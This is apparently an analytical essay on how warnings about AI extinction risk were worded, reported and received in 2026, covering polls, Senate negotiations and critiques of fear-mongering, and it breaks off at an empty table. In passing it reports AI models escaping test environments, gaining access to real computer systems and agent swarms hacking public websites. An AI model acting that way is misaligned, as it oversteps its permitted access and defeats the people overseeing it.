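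Axios wrote in September 2026 that 10% can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for deep uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but that almost nobody outside would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe.

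The public has understood the researchers correctly on the main point. A researcher who sincerely believes that the chance of extinction is 10% is describing a danger as likely as the comparison with the plane implies, and one that would kill far more people. Being unsure about the 10% doesn't make it smaller. Hinton plainly wants this reaction, since he makes the same comparison with a car that might overturn.

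According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, a remaining 10% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable under most frameworks for governing risk. Catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

The comparison with the plane does mislead people about the evidence. An airline's head of safety would base a figure of 10% on test results and records of past failures, so a passenger would be right to think that the evidence ruled out 1% and 30%. No such records exist for superintelligence. A speaker can correct this by saying that the number is a personal judgement and explaining what it is based on, without suggesting that 10% is less serious than it sounds.

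### How Hubinger's number became Coxon's

Coxon's warning of 8 September 2026 gave a date but no probability. Hubinger's reply gave a probability over a longer period, and within days other people had combined the two. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes to Coxon a number he never stated. A petition on the campaigning site Care2, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, presents one man's estimate as the view of a group.

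| Version | Whose view | Likelihood | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | People building AI | "could" | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger, "personally" | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Chen's headline | Coxon | 10% | By 2030 |
| Care2's title | "AI insiders" | 10% | None |

Both rewritten versions keep the 10% but drop "more than", which turns a lower bound into an estimate. Chen's headline combines Coxon's name and deadline with Hubinger's number, and Care2's title mixes the two in a similar way. Coxon did describe a belief that many people in the industry share, that AI could kill everyone, but only Hubinger gave the 10% figure.

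The change of date matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the risk is 10% over ten years and the same in every year. From September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years, so the risk in that time would be:

P(extinction by the end of 2030) = 1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044

The headline's figure is more than double this. Hubinger may not think the risk is the same every year, and his "more than" allows for a higher figure, but he didn't say 10% by 2030.

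Chen quotes both men correctly below the headline, so anyone who reads on can find the mistake. Care2's petition is harder to check because the text under the title doesn't repeat the 10% figure or identify who gave it. The site recorded 29,455 signatures on the petition.

Two examples can't show how common such mistakes are, but they do show that a speaker who gives no number can still be reported as giving one. Coxon gave none, but Chen's headline and 凤凰网 both attributed Hubinger's to him. A speaker who does give a number could make it harder to misreport. If Hubinger had written "I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036", one sentence would have included whose estimate it was, the event and the date, though a headline writer could still have cut those details.

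### Believing it and ranking it

Many people accept that AI might end humanity without treating it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June 2026 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. By subtraction, about 2% both expected extinction and prioritised AI, so most of the 6% presumably had other worries about it.

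The poll's title doesn't match its findings. Respondents called extinction "likely", which is much stronger than "could", and it is hard to say that someone who ranks AI third among political issues doesn't care. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Other voters may believe in the danger but think it is distant, or see nothing a politician could do about it.

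The pattern predates the events of 2026. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In that survey, 22% of US adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, while an estimated 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

Far more people say yes when a pollster asks about a possibility. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure of 63%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day as the Common Dreams article and possibly about the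 same poll, reported that about two thirds saw a moderate risk.

Other differences between the polls must explain some of the gap between 27% and 73%. The first poll asked voters what they thought likely, the second asked all adults what concerned them, and the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger came between the two. Still, a gap this large suggests that many Americans distinguish between what AI could do and what it probably will do. Advocates who say "could" can expect wide agreement, but the people who agree may not share their estimate of the risk.

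Those people may also have different dangers in mind. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents harming it on their own. Hinton's and Christiano's best-known probabilities are for AI taking over, which is the less common worry.

Concern has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans surveyed from 18 to 21 September called the risks of AI very serious. Liberals and conservatives had access to the same warnings, so differences in wording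 are unlikely to explain why only liberals became more concerned.

People can give AI low priority and still support regulating it. A Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Advocates still face a difficulty, because politicians can safely ignore a view that 86% of people hold if few of them vote on it.

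### Jobs and children instead of extinction

One response is to stop talking to the public about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of prominent warnings have failed to mobilise people, and that campaigners should talk about harms closer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs or dangerous chatbots. They hope that public anger about these harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

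A study tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the abstract, existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

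This is good evidence that Americans in 2025, given a choice, found messages about jobs more compelling, but weak evidence that warnings about extinction don't work. The method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. The test had no control group, and nobody had to sign or do anything. In the experiments that did have a control group, warnings about catastrophe changed people's views, and Johanna's frightening article increased support for a pause. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message can lower its average, as happened with mental health.

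Trippenbach and colleagues also offer psychological explanations, such as people pushing away reminders of death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this happening with AI. They note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news of a teenager's suicide. This fits their argument, but they concede that search data are volatile and a limited guide to lasting interest.

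Public awareness has since changed. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, regularly surveys about 300 Americans, asking them to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7% named AI in December 2022, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The group warns that some people don't take the question seriously and that the 34% means little by itself. But the rise of ten points within a year is hard to attribute to chance, and the question didn't mention AI. The rise weakens the claim that the public can't engage with the idea of extinction, though naming a danger takes much less commitment than campaigning against it.

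The paper reports that people in focus groups cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which weakens the case for talking about jobs. A campaign about children may get further, but lawmakers could respond with age limits for chatbots and do nothing about the development of superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that danger and say campaigners would have to deliberately connect the everyday harms to wider rules. To do so, campaigners would have to explain why a rule written for chatbots should also cover systems that nobody has built yet, which would again require them to say what those systems could do.

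## How warnings with and without numbers were received, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, some prominent warnings about AI catastrophe have given a probability and others have not, so the responses to each kind can be compared. The comparison is much weaker than an experiment, because the speakers, the technology and the politics changed along with the wording. It is weakest for the warning that spread furthest, Jacob Coxon's post of September 2026, because the post gave no number but Evan Hubinger supplied one so soon afterwards that the effects of the two are hard to separate.

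### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) recalls that Hinton told the *New York Times* he used to think general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. Two years later, on CBS, Hinton put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Lichtenberg thinks the 2023 warning had to persuade people entirely on its merits, because there was no public anger to build on. ChatGPT was five months old, most people were still astonished by it, and data centres were not yet a political issue.

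The Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement the same month. It seems to have reached officials more than the public. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her State of the Union speech that September. Quoting it was easy because it didn't commit her to an estimate. Trippenbach and colleagues noted that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low after the statement's release.

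The May statement made less of an impression on Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who was organising a series of private forums on AI for his colleagues. His prepared remarks opening the December 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios mentioned the March open letter demanding a pause, but not the May statement (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement, Eighth AI Insight Forum*). Perhaps a demand is easier to remember than a ranking of priorities, though one speech is weak evidence of that.

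### Thirty seconds for a p(doom)

Schumer also asked for numbers. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that he began the discussion by asking all 17 participants to give their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for human-level AI in 30 seconds or less. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some found it "surreal" to hear the question in the Senate. The question does not appear in Schumer's prepared remarks, where he said the aim was "not to cause panic" and asked for specific policies.

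A senator could learn little from the answers. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, gave a figure in the double digits but thought it wasn't worth being exact. He told Miller's publication that the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) were all unacceptable, so on his view the Senate should do the same thing at any of them.

Russell rejected the question, arguing that people will decide what happens. "We're not just trying to predict the weather here," he said. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at a technology think tank, also gave no number, but put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Her comparison probably sounded more dismissive than many percentages would have.

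According to Russell, several participants put the probability of AI catastrophe at zero, and they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. If he was right, their answers probably reflected that interest more than the risk. Russell thought a sceptic should at least know how to control AI systems, and nobody in the room claimed to know.

Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panellists had taken a calmer approach than many AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Todd Young, a Republican senator who helped organise the forums, wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring risk levels between "doomsday" and "not doomsday". He was sensible to treat the differences between answers to the p(doom) question as something to investigate.

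The organisers expected Senate committees to start drafting laws in early 2024. Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill on extreme risks from AI before he left the Senate in January 2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called it the first comprehensive legislation on existential risks from AI and hoped the next Congress would build on it.

### Warnings from inside the companies

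Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He gave no probability, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same month. The board had fired and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November, and Lichtenberg suggests that much of the public saw the two departures as a continuation of that boardroom drama.

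In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from the safeguards team at Anthropic and warned that "the world is in peril". His post reached about one million views in 48 hours.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. The total later rose to roughly 1,400, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Press accounts of the letter mention no probability.

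By then people had much more to worry about than in 2023. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, PBS reported. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. The White House had already used national security powers in June to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

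Congress was also working on AI laws before Coxon resigned. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar came close to agreeing on a bill in July. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* relays a report that disagreements with Anthropic then held it up. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders against them. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Klobuchar nevertheless promised on 30 July that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess.

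On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a much stricter proposal in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all AI companies.

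### Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply

Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon urged other researchers to use the moment to call for different conditions.

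Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months and left two months before he would have received any equity. Axios's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that the post had over 115 million views by the next day, and Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million by 10 September.

Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in his reply. He also wrote that he thought Anthropic, his employer, was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and that it was unclear whether it was heading towards one.

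Israel Hayom (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he replied within minutes of the resignation becoming public, but The Next Web dates the reply to the following day. If he replied within minutes, almost everyone who saw Coxon's post saw it after the number was public.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years" and that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton, who used to lead a safety research team there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team wrote, in a personal capacity, that the industry needed to slow down.

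Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term", and reports that Hinton also backed the warning.

The companies did not dispute that the danger was real. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had always been open about the "unprecedented risks" of AI and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing development.

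### The response in Washington

Within two days, members of both parties called for action. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI, according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Cruz, whose Senate committee would handle the bill, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

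By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Their ideas ranged from a "kill switch" in every AI system to Sanders's ban, and some wanted a special committee on AI. The senior Democrat on an existing committee, speaking anonymously, supported a special committee partly because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn so much about AI. But this lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong, and said that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility.

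Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring up a narrow bill on data centres in that time. On 13 September he told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

On 10 September, President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). His worry was losing the AI race, according to IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). Four days later, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and promised that nobody would stop AI during his term.

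Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the reaction as a "doom loop" and thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with government could reduce the dangers. The administration he served in had taken two models offline three months earlier, so it was evidently willing to restrict AI for national security reasons.

The Senate bill briefly looked more likely to pass. Sources told Semafor that it was the only proposal with a chance before 2027, and that senators might introduce it the following week. Cruz wrote that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which are very different from the risk of an AI system killing everyone on its own initiative.

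Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the draft would have made companies design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of some models, with federal courts involved. This was close to the question that had delayed the bill in July. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that by 11 September senators were again disagreeing about how far to go.

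Supporters of regulation kept pressing for it, mostly without citing extinction probabilities. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger to computer systems.

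On 16 September, ARI (2026) published a letter to the Senate from a broad group of organisations, including Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The organisations cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and described the risks as "catastrophic and plausibly existential". They asked for binding government safety standards and independent audits. They did not use Hubinger's estimate, which was eight days old and well known.

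On the same day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance of action before the election was almost gone. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the talks had reached a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

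On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, California passed a law that made it the first state to set rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Legislators must have drafted the law well before the post, which at most drew some attention to it.

### Comparing the warnings

The table puts the main warnings side by side. Lichtenberg is the source for the views of Leike's and Sharma's posts.

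| Warning | Likelihood given | Messenger | Views on X | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | 10% to 20% in later interviews | Celebrated scientist | No comparable count | No rush of proposals from both parties |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None; "a global priority" | Hundreds of experts and executives | No comparable count | Von der Leyen quoted it |
| Leike resigns, May 2024 | None | Senior safety researcher at OpenAI | 6.1 million | No rush of proposals from both parties |
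| Sharma resigns, February 2026 | None | Safety researcher at Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours | No rush of proposals from both parties |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | None reported | Over 1,100 staff, later about 1,400 | No comparable count | Senators were already negotiating a bill |
| Coxon resigns, 8 September 2026 | None; "could", by the end of the decade | Little-known researcher leaving Anthropic | Over 115 million in about a day | Dozens in Congress call for action; Senate talks stall |
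| Hubinger replies, 8 or 9 September 2026 | More than 10% within the next decade | Anthropic's serving head of alignment science | No separate count | Same as for Coxon |

How many people a warning reaches doesn't depend only on whether it gives a probability. Sharma and Coxon both resigned from Anthropic in 2026 without giving one, but Coxon's post drew more than a hundred times as many views as Sharma's in less time. View counts are higher than the number of people who paid attention, because the same person can see a post several times and scroll past it each time.

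Seniority does not explain how widely a warning spread, either. Hinton is far more distinguished than Coxon, and Leike had a more important job. But Coxon gave up his equity, which made it harder to say that he was talking up his shares, and colleagues still at Anthropic quickly backed him. Sutskever's and Leike's departures looked like part of a quarrel within OpenAI, whereas Coxon criticised two rival companies, and people at both agreed with much of what he wrote.

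Wording may still have mattered. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the sentence he quotes is about a company's priorities, while Coxon warned that everyone could die by the end of the decade. Sharma's "the world is in peril" is alarming but doesn't specify the peril or when it might come. An advocate can name the event and the date without giving a probability, and Coxon's post is at least consistent with the idea that this helps. His post was less specific about what the public should do, and a Fortune reporter complained that it left people anxious and unsure what to do next.

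Opposition to data centres probably made the public more willing to listen to the warnings. Lichtenberg notes that several trackers show a majority turning against data centres in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. The only AI bill that Johnson planned to bring to the floor that week was about data centres, which suggests that politicians felt more pressure over them than over extinction.

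This explains why people might distrust AI companies, but not why they shared this post. Opposition was already widespread in July, when more than a thousand employees signed their letter after reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. If public anger and escaped models had been enough, the letter should have caused a similar uproar. Perhaps it didn't because it asked for tools to manage the pace of development, which is a much duller message than a warning that everyone could die, and because no signatory had a dramatic personal story.

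Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can start through an accident of timing or a few early shares from large accounts. This explains the enormous gap in attention between Coxon and Sharma well, but it would explain the reverse almost as well. The theory applies equally to true and false claims, so 150 million views are not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

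The escaped agents are the most likely to have influenced politicians, because Hawley, Blumenthal and Representative Lori Trahan all cited them, Trahan while promoting a bill to oversee advanced models. ARI and its allies cited them too. Legislators can point to an attack on a real computer system without first persuading anyone about superintelligence. The resignation gave them an occasion to bring up the attack.

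### What the number added

Axios thought the story became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed Coxon. That seems right, but Hubinger did more than give a number. He was a senior employee confirming what a departing colleague had said, and he admitted that the company had no plan for the central problem. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the insiders' responses more shocking than the resignation. The Next Web argues that the number was newsworthy because of who gave it, whether or not it was correct.

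Similar numbers had been public for years without this effect. Hinton and Dario Amodei had given figures at least as high, and Nolan points out that the typical researcher in a 2022 survey put the risk at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Someone shocked by 10% in September 2026 may never have heard these estimates, but the figures alone had not been enough to make the news.

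Marks's post is the closest match to Hubinger's that doesn't give a number. Like Hubinger, he led a safety team at Anthropic and wrote that AI could cause extinction soon and that nobody had a reliable way to align it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) counted three Anthropic researchers who had gone public, but the Reuters reports attributed the warnings to two, Coxon and Hubinger. This is some evidence that the percentage got Hubinger more attention, though his blunt "kill all humans", his job and the speed of his reply could each explain it too.

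The number changed what people discussed. Hinton could judge the 10% estimate, which he called "not unreasonable", and journalists could compare it with the risk people accept from a plane. Some headlines also attributed its author's figure or deadline to Coxon, as in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026).

The evidence doesn't support crediting the number for the bills. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Semafor's sources said Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune. But Klobuchar had promised that bill in July, so the resignation at most gave it new momentum. Sanders had announced his ban five days before the post. The fall in AI stocks on 14 September isn't good evidence of the number's effect either, because *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*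 (Rozen, 2026) links it to industry leaders' calls for slower development.

There is equally little evidence that stating a number did harm. The anonymous Democrat's remark about "extreme predictions" was about Coxon, who had not stated a probability. When Trump used the word "hoax", he rejected the claim that AI could destroy humanity as firmly as any estimate of how likely that is. An advocate who dropped the percentage to sound more reasonable would have gained nothing with either of them.

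## Whether the warnings are fear-mongering

People who call the warnings fear-mongering make several different accusations. Donald Trump, for example, called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Some critics think AI companies use the warnings as advertising, or to get laws that suit them. Others think the warnings are untrue, distract people from harms AI already causes, frighten the public without giving it anything to do, or push unstable people towards violence. Evidence for one accusation may not support another. For example, a company could exploit a real danger to sell shares, and a researcher with nothing to sell could frighten people with a theory that is sincerely held but mistaken.

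### Fear as advertising

A product that could end civilization must be very powerful, and investors pay a lot for powerful products. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and cites Sam Altman's 2023 remark that "We face existential risk". According to Axios, many people read Evan Hubinger's September 2026 post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Anthropic was then weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

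The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such statements "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a slick paper to warn that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. The comparison shows how strange the companies' position is, but it fits poorly with the theory that the warnings are marketing, because such a warning would ruin Ford. An AI company gains from one only if its audience takes the danger as a sign that the technology is powerful and overlooks the other implications.

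The warnings were poor advertising for Anthropic. The Next Web reports that David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the company's share sale must wait until somebody had investigated Jacob Coxon's claims. An advertiser would also have left out Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon had little to gain, because he had given up his Anthropic equity. He still owns equity in OpenAI, as Axios notes, but he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly too.

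The fear is also older than the companies, so they didn't invent it to sell chatbots, although they may still profit from it. New Lines Magazine describes a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI that reportedly gave several members of Eliezer Yudkowsky's forum nightmares around 2010, about five years before Altman and others founded OpenAI. Altman seems to have seen both the danger and the business opportunity early on. Newell Street's *On AI Doom* quotes him saying in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

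In August 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the whole argument about messaging (quoted in Willison, 2026). He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, but blamed a long-standing distrust of companies and governments. He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies "haven't yet delivered" on their promises to benefit the world. The public's negative view also means that the warnings, if they are marketing, have not made AI popular.

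A speaker's financial interest doesn't show that a warning is false, but it is a good reason to want independent evidence, which outsiders often can't get. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the leading companies work with models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future models months ahead. The companies may be right about dangers that nobody else can see yet, but they are asking others to trust them.

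### Fear as a route to favourable laws

Karl Bode, a critic of the technology industry, thinks executives want to "scare lawmakers into passing regulation they get to write". In *Selling You The End Of The World*, he argues that they want rules that hamper smaller and foreign competitors but don't restrict how the executives' own companies treat workers and consumers. Sacks accused Anthropic of much the same thing in October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI.

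Regulation can favour large AI companies over smaller rivals. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for a $5 million safety audit. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. One commenter on Newport's blog thinks regulation would make it little harder for new companies to enter the industry, because entering already takes so much capital. Another replies that a smaller rival would also need an expensive, specialised legal department. Legislators could avoid the problem by exempting small developers.

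Whether this accusation is fair therefore depends on the law a speaker asks for. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would stop the leading companies first, so it is hard to see as a favour to them. Anthropic's resistance to court-backed enforcement in the Senate talks fits Bode's theory better, which is some reason to read the company's proposals sceptically. It has no bearing on the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely.

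Other critics accuse the companies of trying to avoid regulation. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that executives call AI dangerous to keep regulators away and give large companies more control over the technology. But executives can oppose regulation without warning of danger. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $50 million to a political group that fights AI rules and the candidates who support them. Companies in the same industry want different things from the government, and a desire for regulation and a desire to avoid it can't both explain why people warn about extinction.

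### Whether the technology supports the claims

Newport's criticism after Hubinger's post was more technical. In his account, the systems worth worrying about are agents, ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action, carry it out and report back. Most agents are harmless, and millions of programmers use them. The dangerous ones have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed and few limits on the commands they run, and they work for days without supervision. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He does not believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own, because language models' abilities are too uneven. He also thinks the companies would lose almost nothing by stopping their development.

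Newport expects serious harm from these agents, supports a boycott and suggests that Congress should act. His own headline, that Anthropic "Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People", is at least as alarming as anything Hubinger wrote, and less accurate, because it describes a warning as a threat. Gary Marcus, another AI researcher, similarly told Business Insider that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks but that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, according to The Next Web. Yann LeCun has long considered doom very unlikely.

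Newport assumes that Hubinger had the agents of summer 2026 in mind. But City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about superintelligence. They disagree about whether developers can get from one to the other, and doubts about language models only partly answer that. The author of *On AI Doom* shares Newport's doubts. In May 2026 he gave a 15% chance that present methods alone would lead within ten years to AI as capable as an average professional at nearly all mental work, a 25% chance that it would take a breakthrough or two, and a 60% chance that it would not happen in that time. If Newport is right and the 15% drops out, the chance is still:

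P(such AI within ten years, given that present methods are not enough) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.60) ≈ 0.29

Superintelligence would be a further step, and losing control of it would be another. But someone can agree with Newport about language models and still find Hubinger's warning reasonable. Newport's argument has also become harder to make as AI has improved. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and Axios describes the past year's leaps in autonomy, hacking and AI research as "breathtaking".

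The critics have a stronger case against particular stories. Quanta Magazine (2026) examines a well-known anecdote about GPT-4 that OpenAI published in its system card, the document describing a model's testing and failures. OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, and others have repeated the story without them. Readers thought the model had done more on its own than it had. An advocate who uses such a story to show that catastrophe is credible should say what the humans did.

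*On AI Doom* finds few earlier cases in which experts seriously feared that a new technology would cause extinction, though some people dismiss the warnings about AI because earlier generations also expected technology to end the world. Geneticists suspended some of their experiments in 1974, but they were not worried about extinction and resumed within about a year under new safety rules. The physicists working on the atomic bomb worried about igniting the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not happen. A warning can also look like fear-mongering afterwards because people acted on it in time. The millennium bug is the usual example of a false alarm, but many systems would have failed if governments and companies had not spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs.

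### Attention to present harms

Critics in a BBC article, *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, say that AI companies benefit when people fixate on the apocalypse because it distracts them from damage the companies are already doing. In the article, the linguist Emily Bender lists environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco companies, which responded to bad news in the 1950s by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future dangers.

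Part of this is testable. If warnings about extinction distract people, those who have just read some should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that those about extinction and those about present harms would differ in content but not in tone.

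The table shows how reading about extinction changed people's views of AI's present harms, compared with reading nothing. The last column adjusts for the many hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Reliable after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
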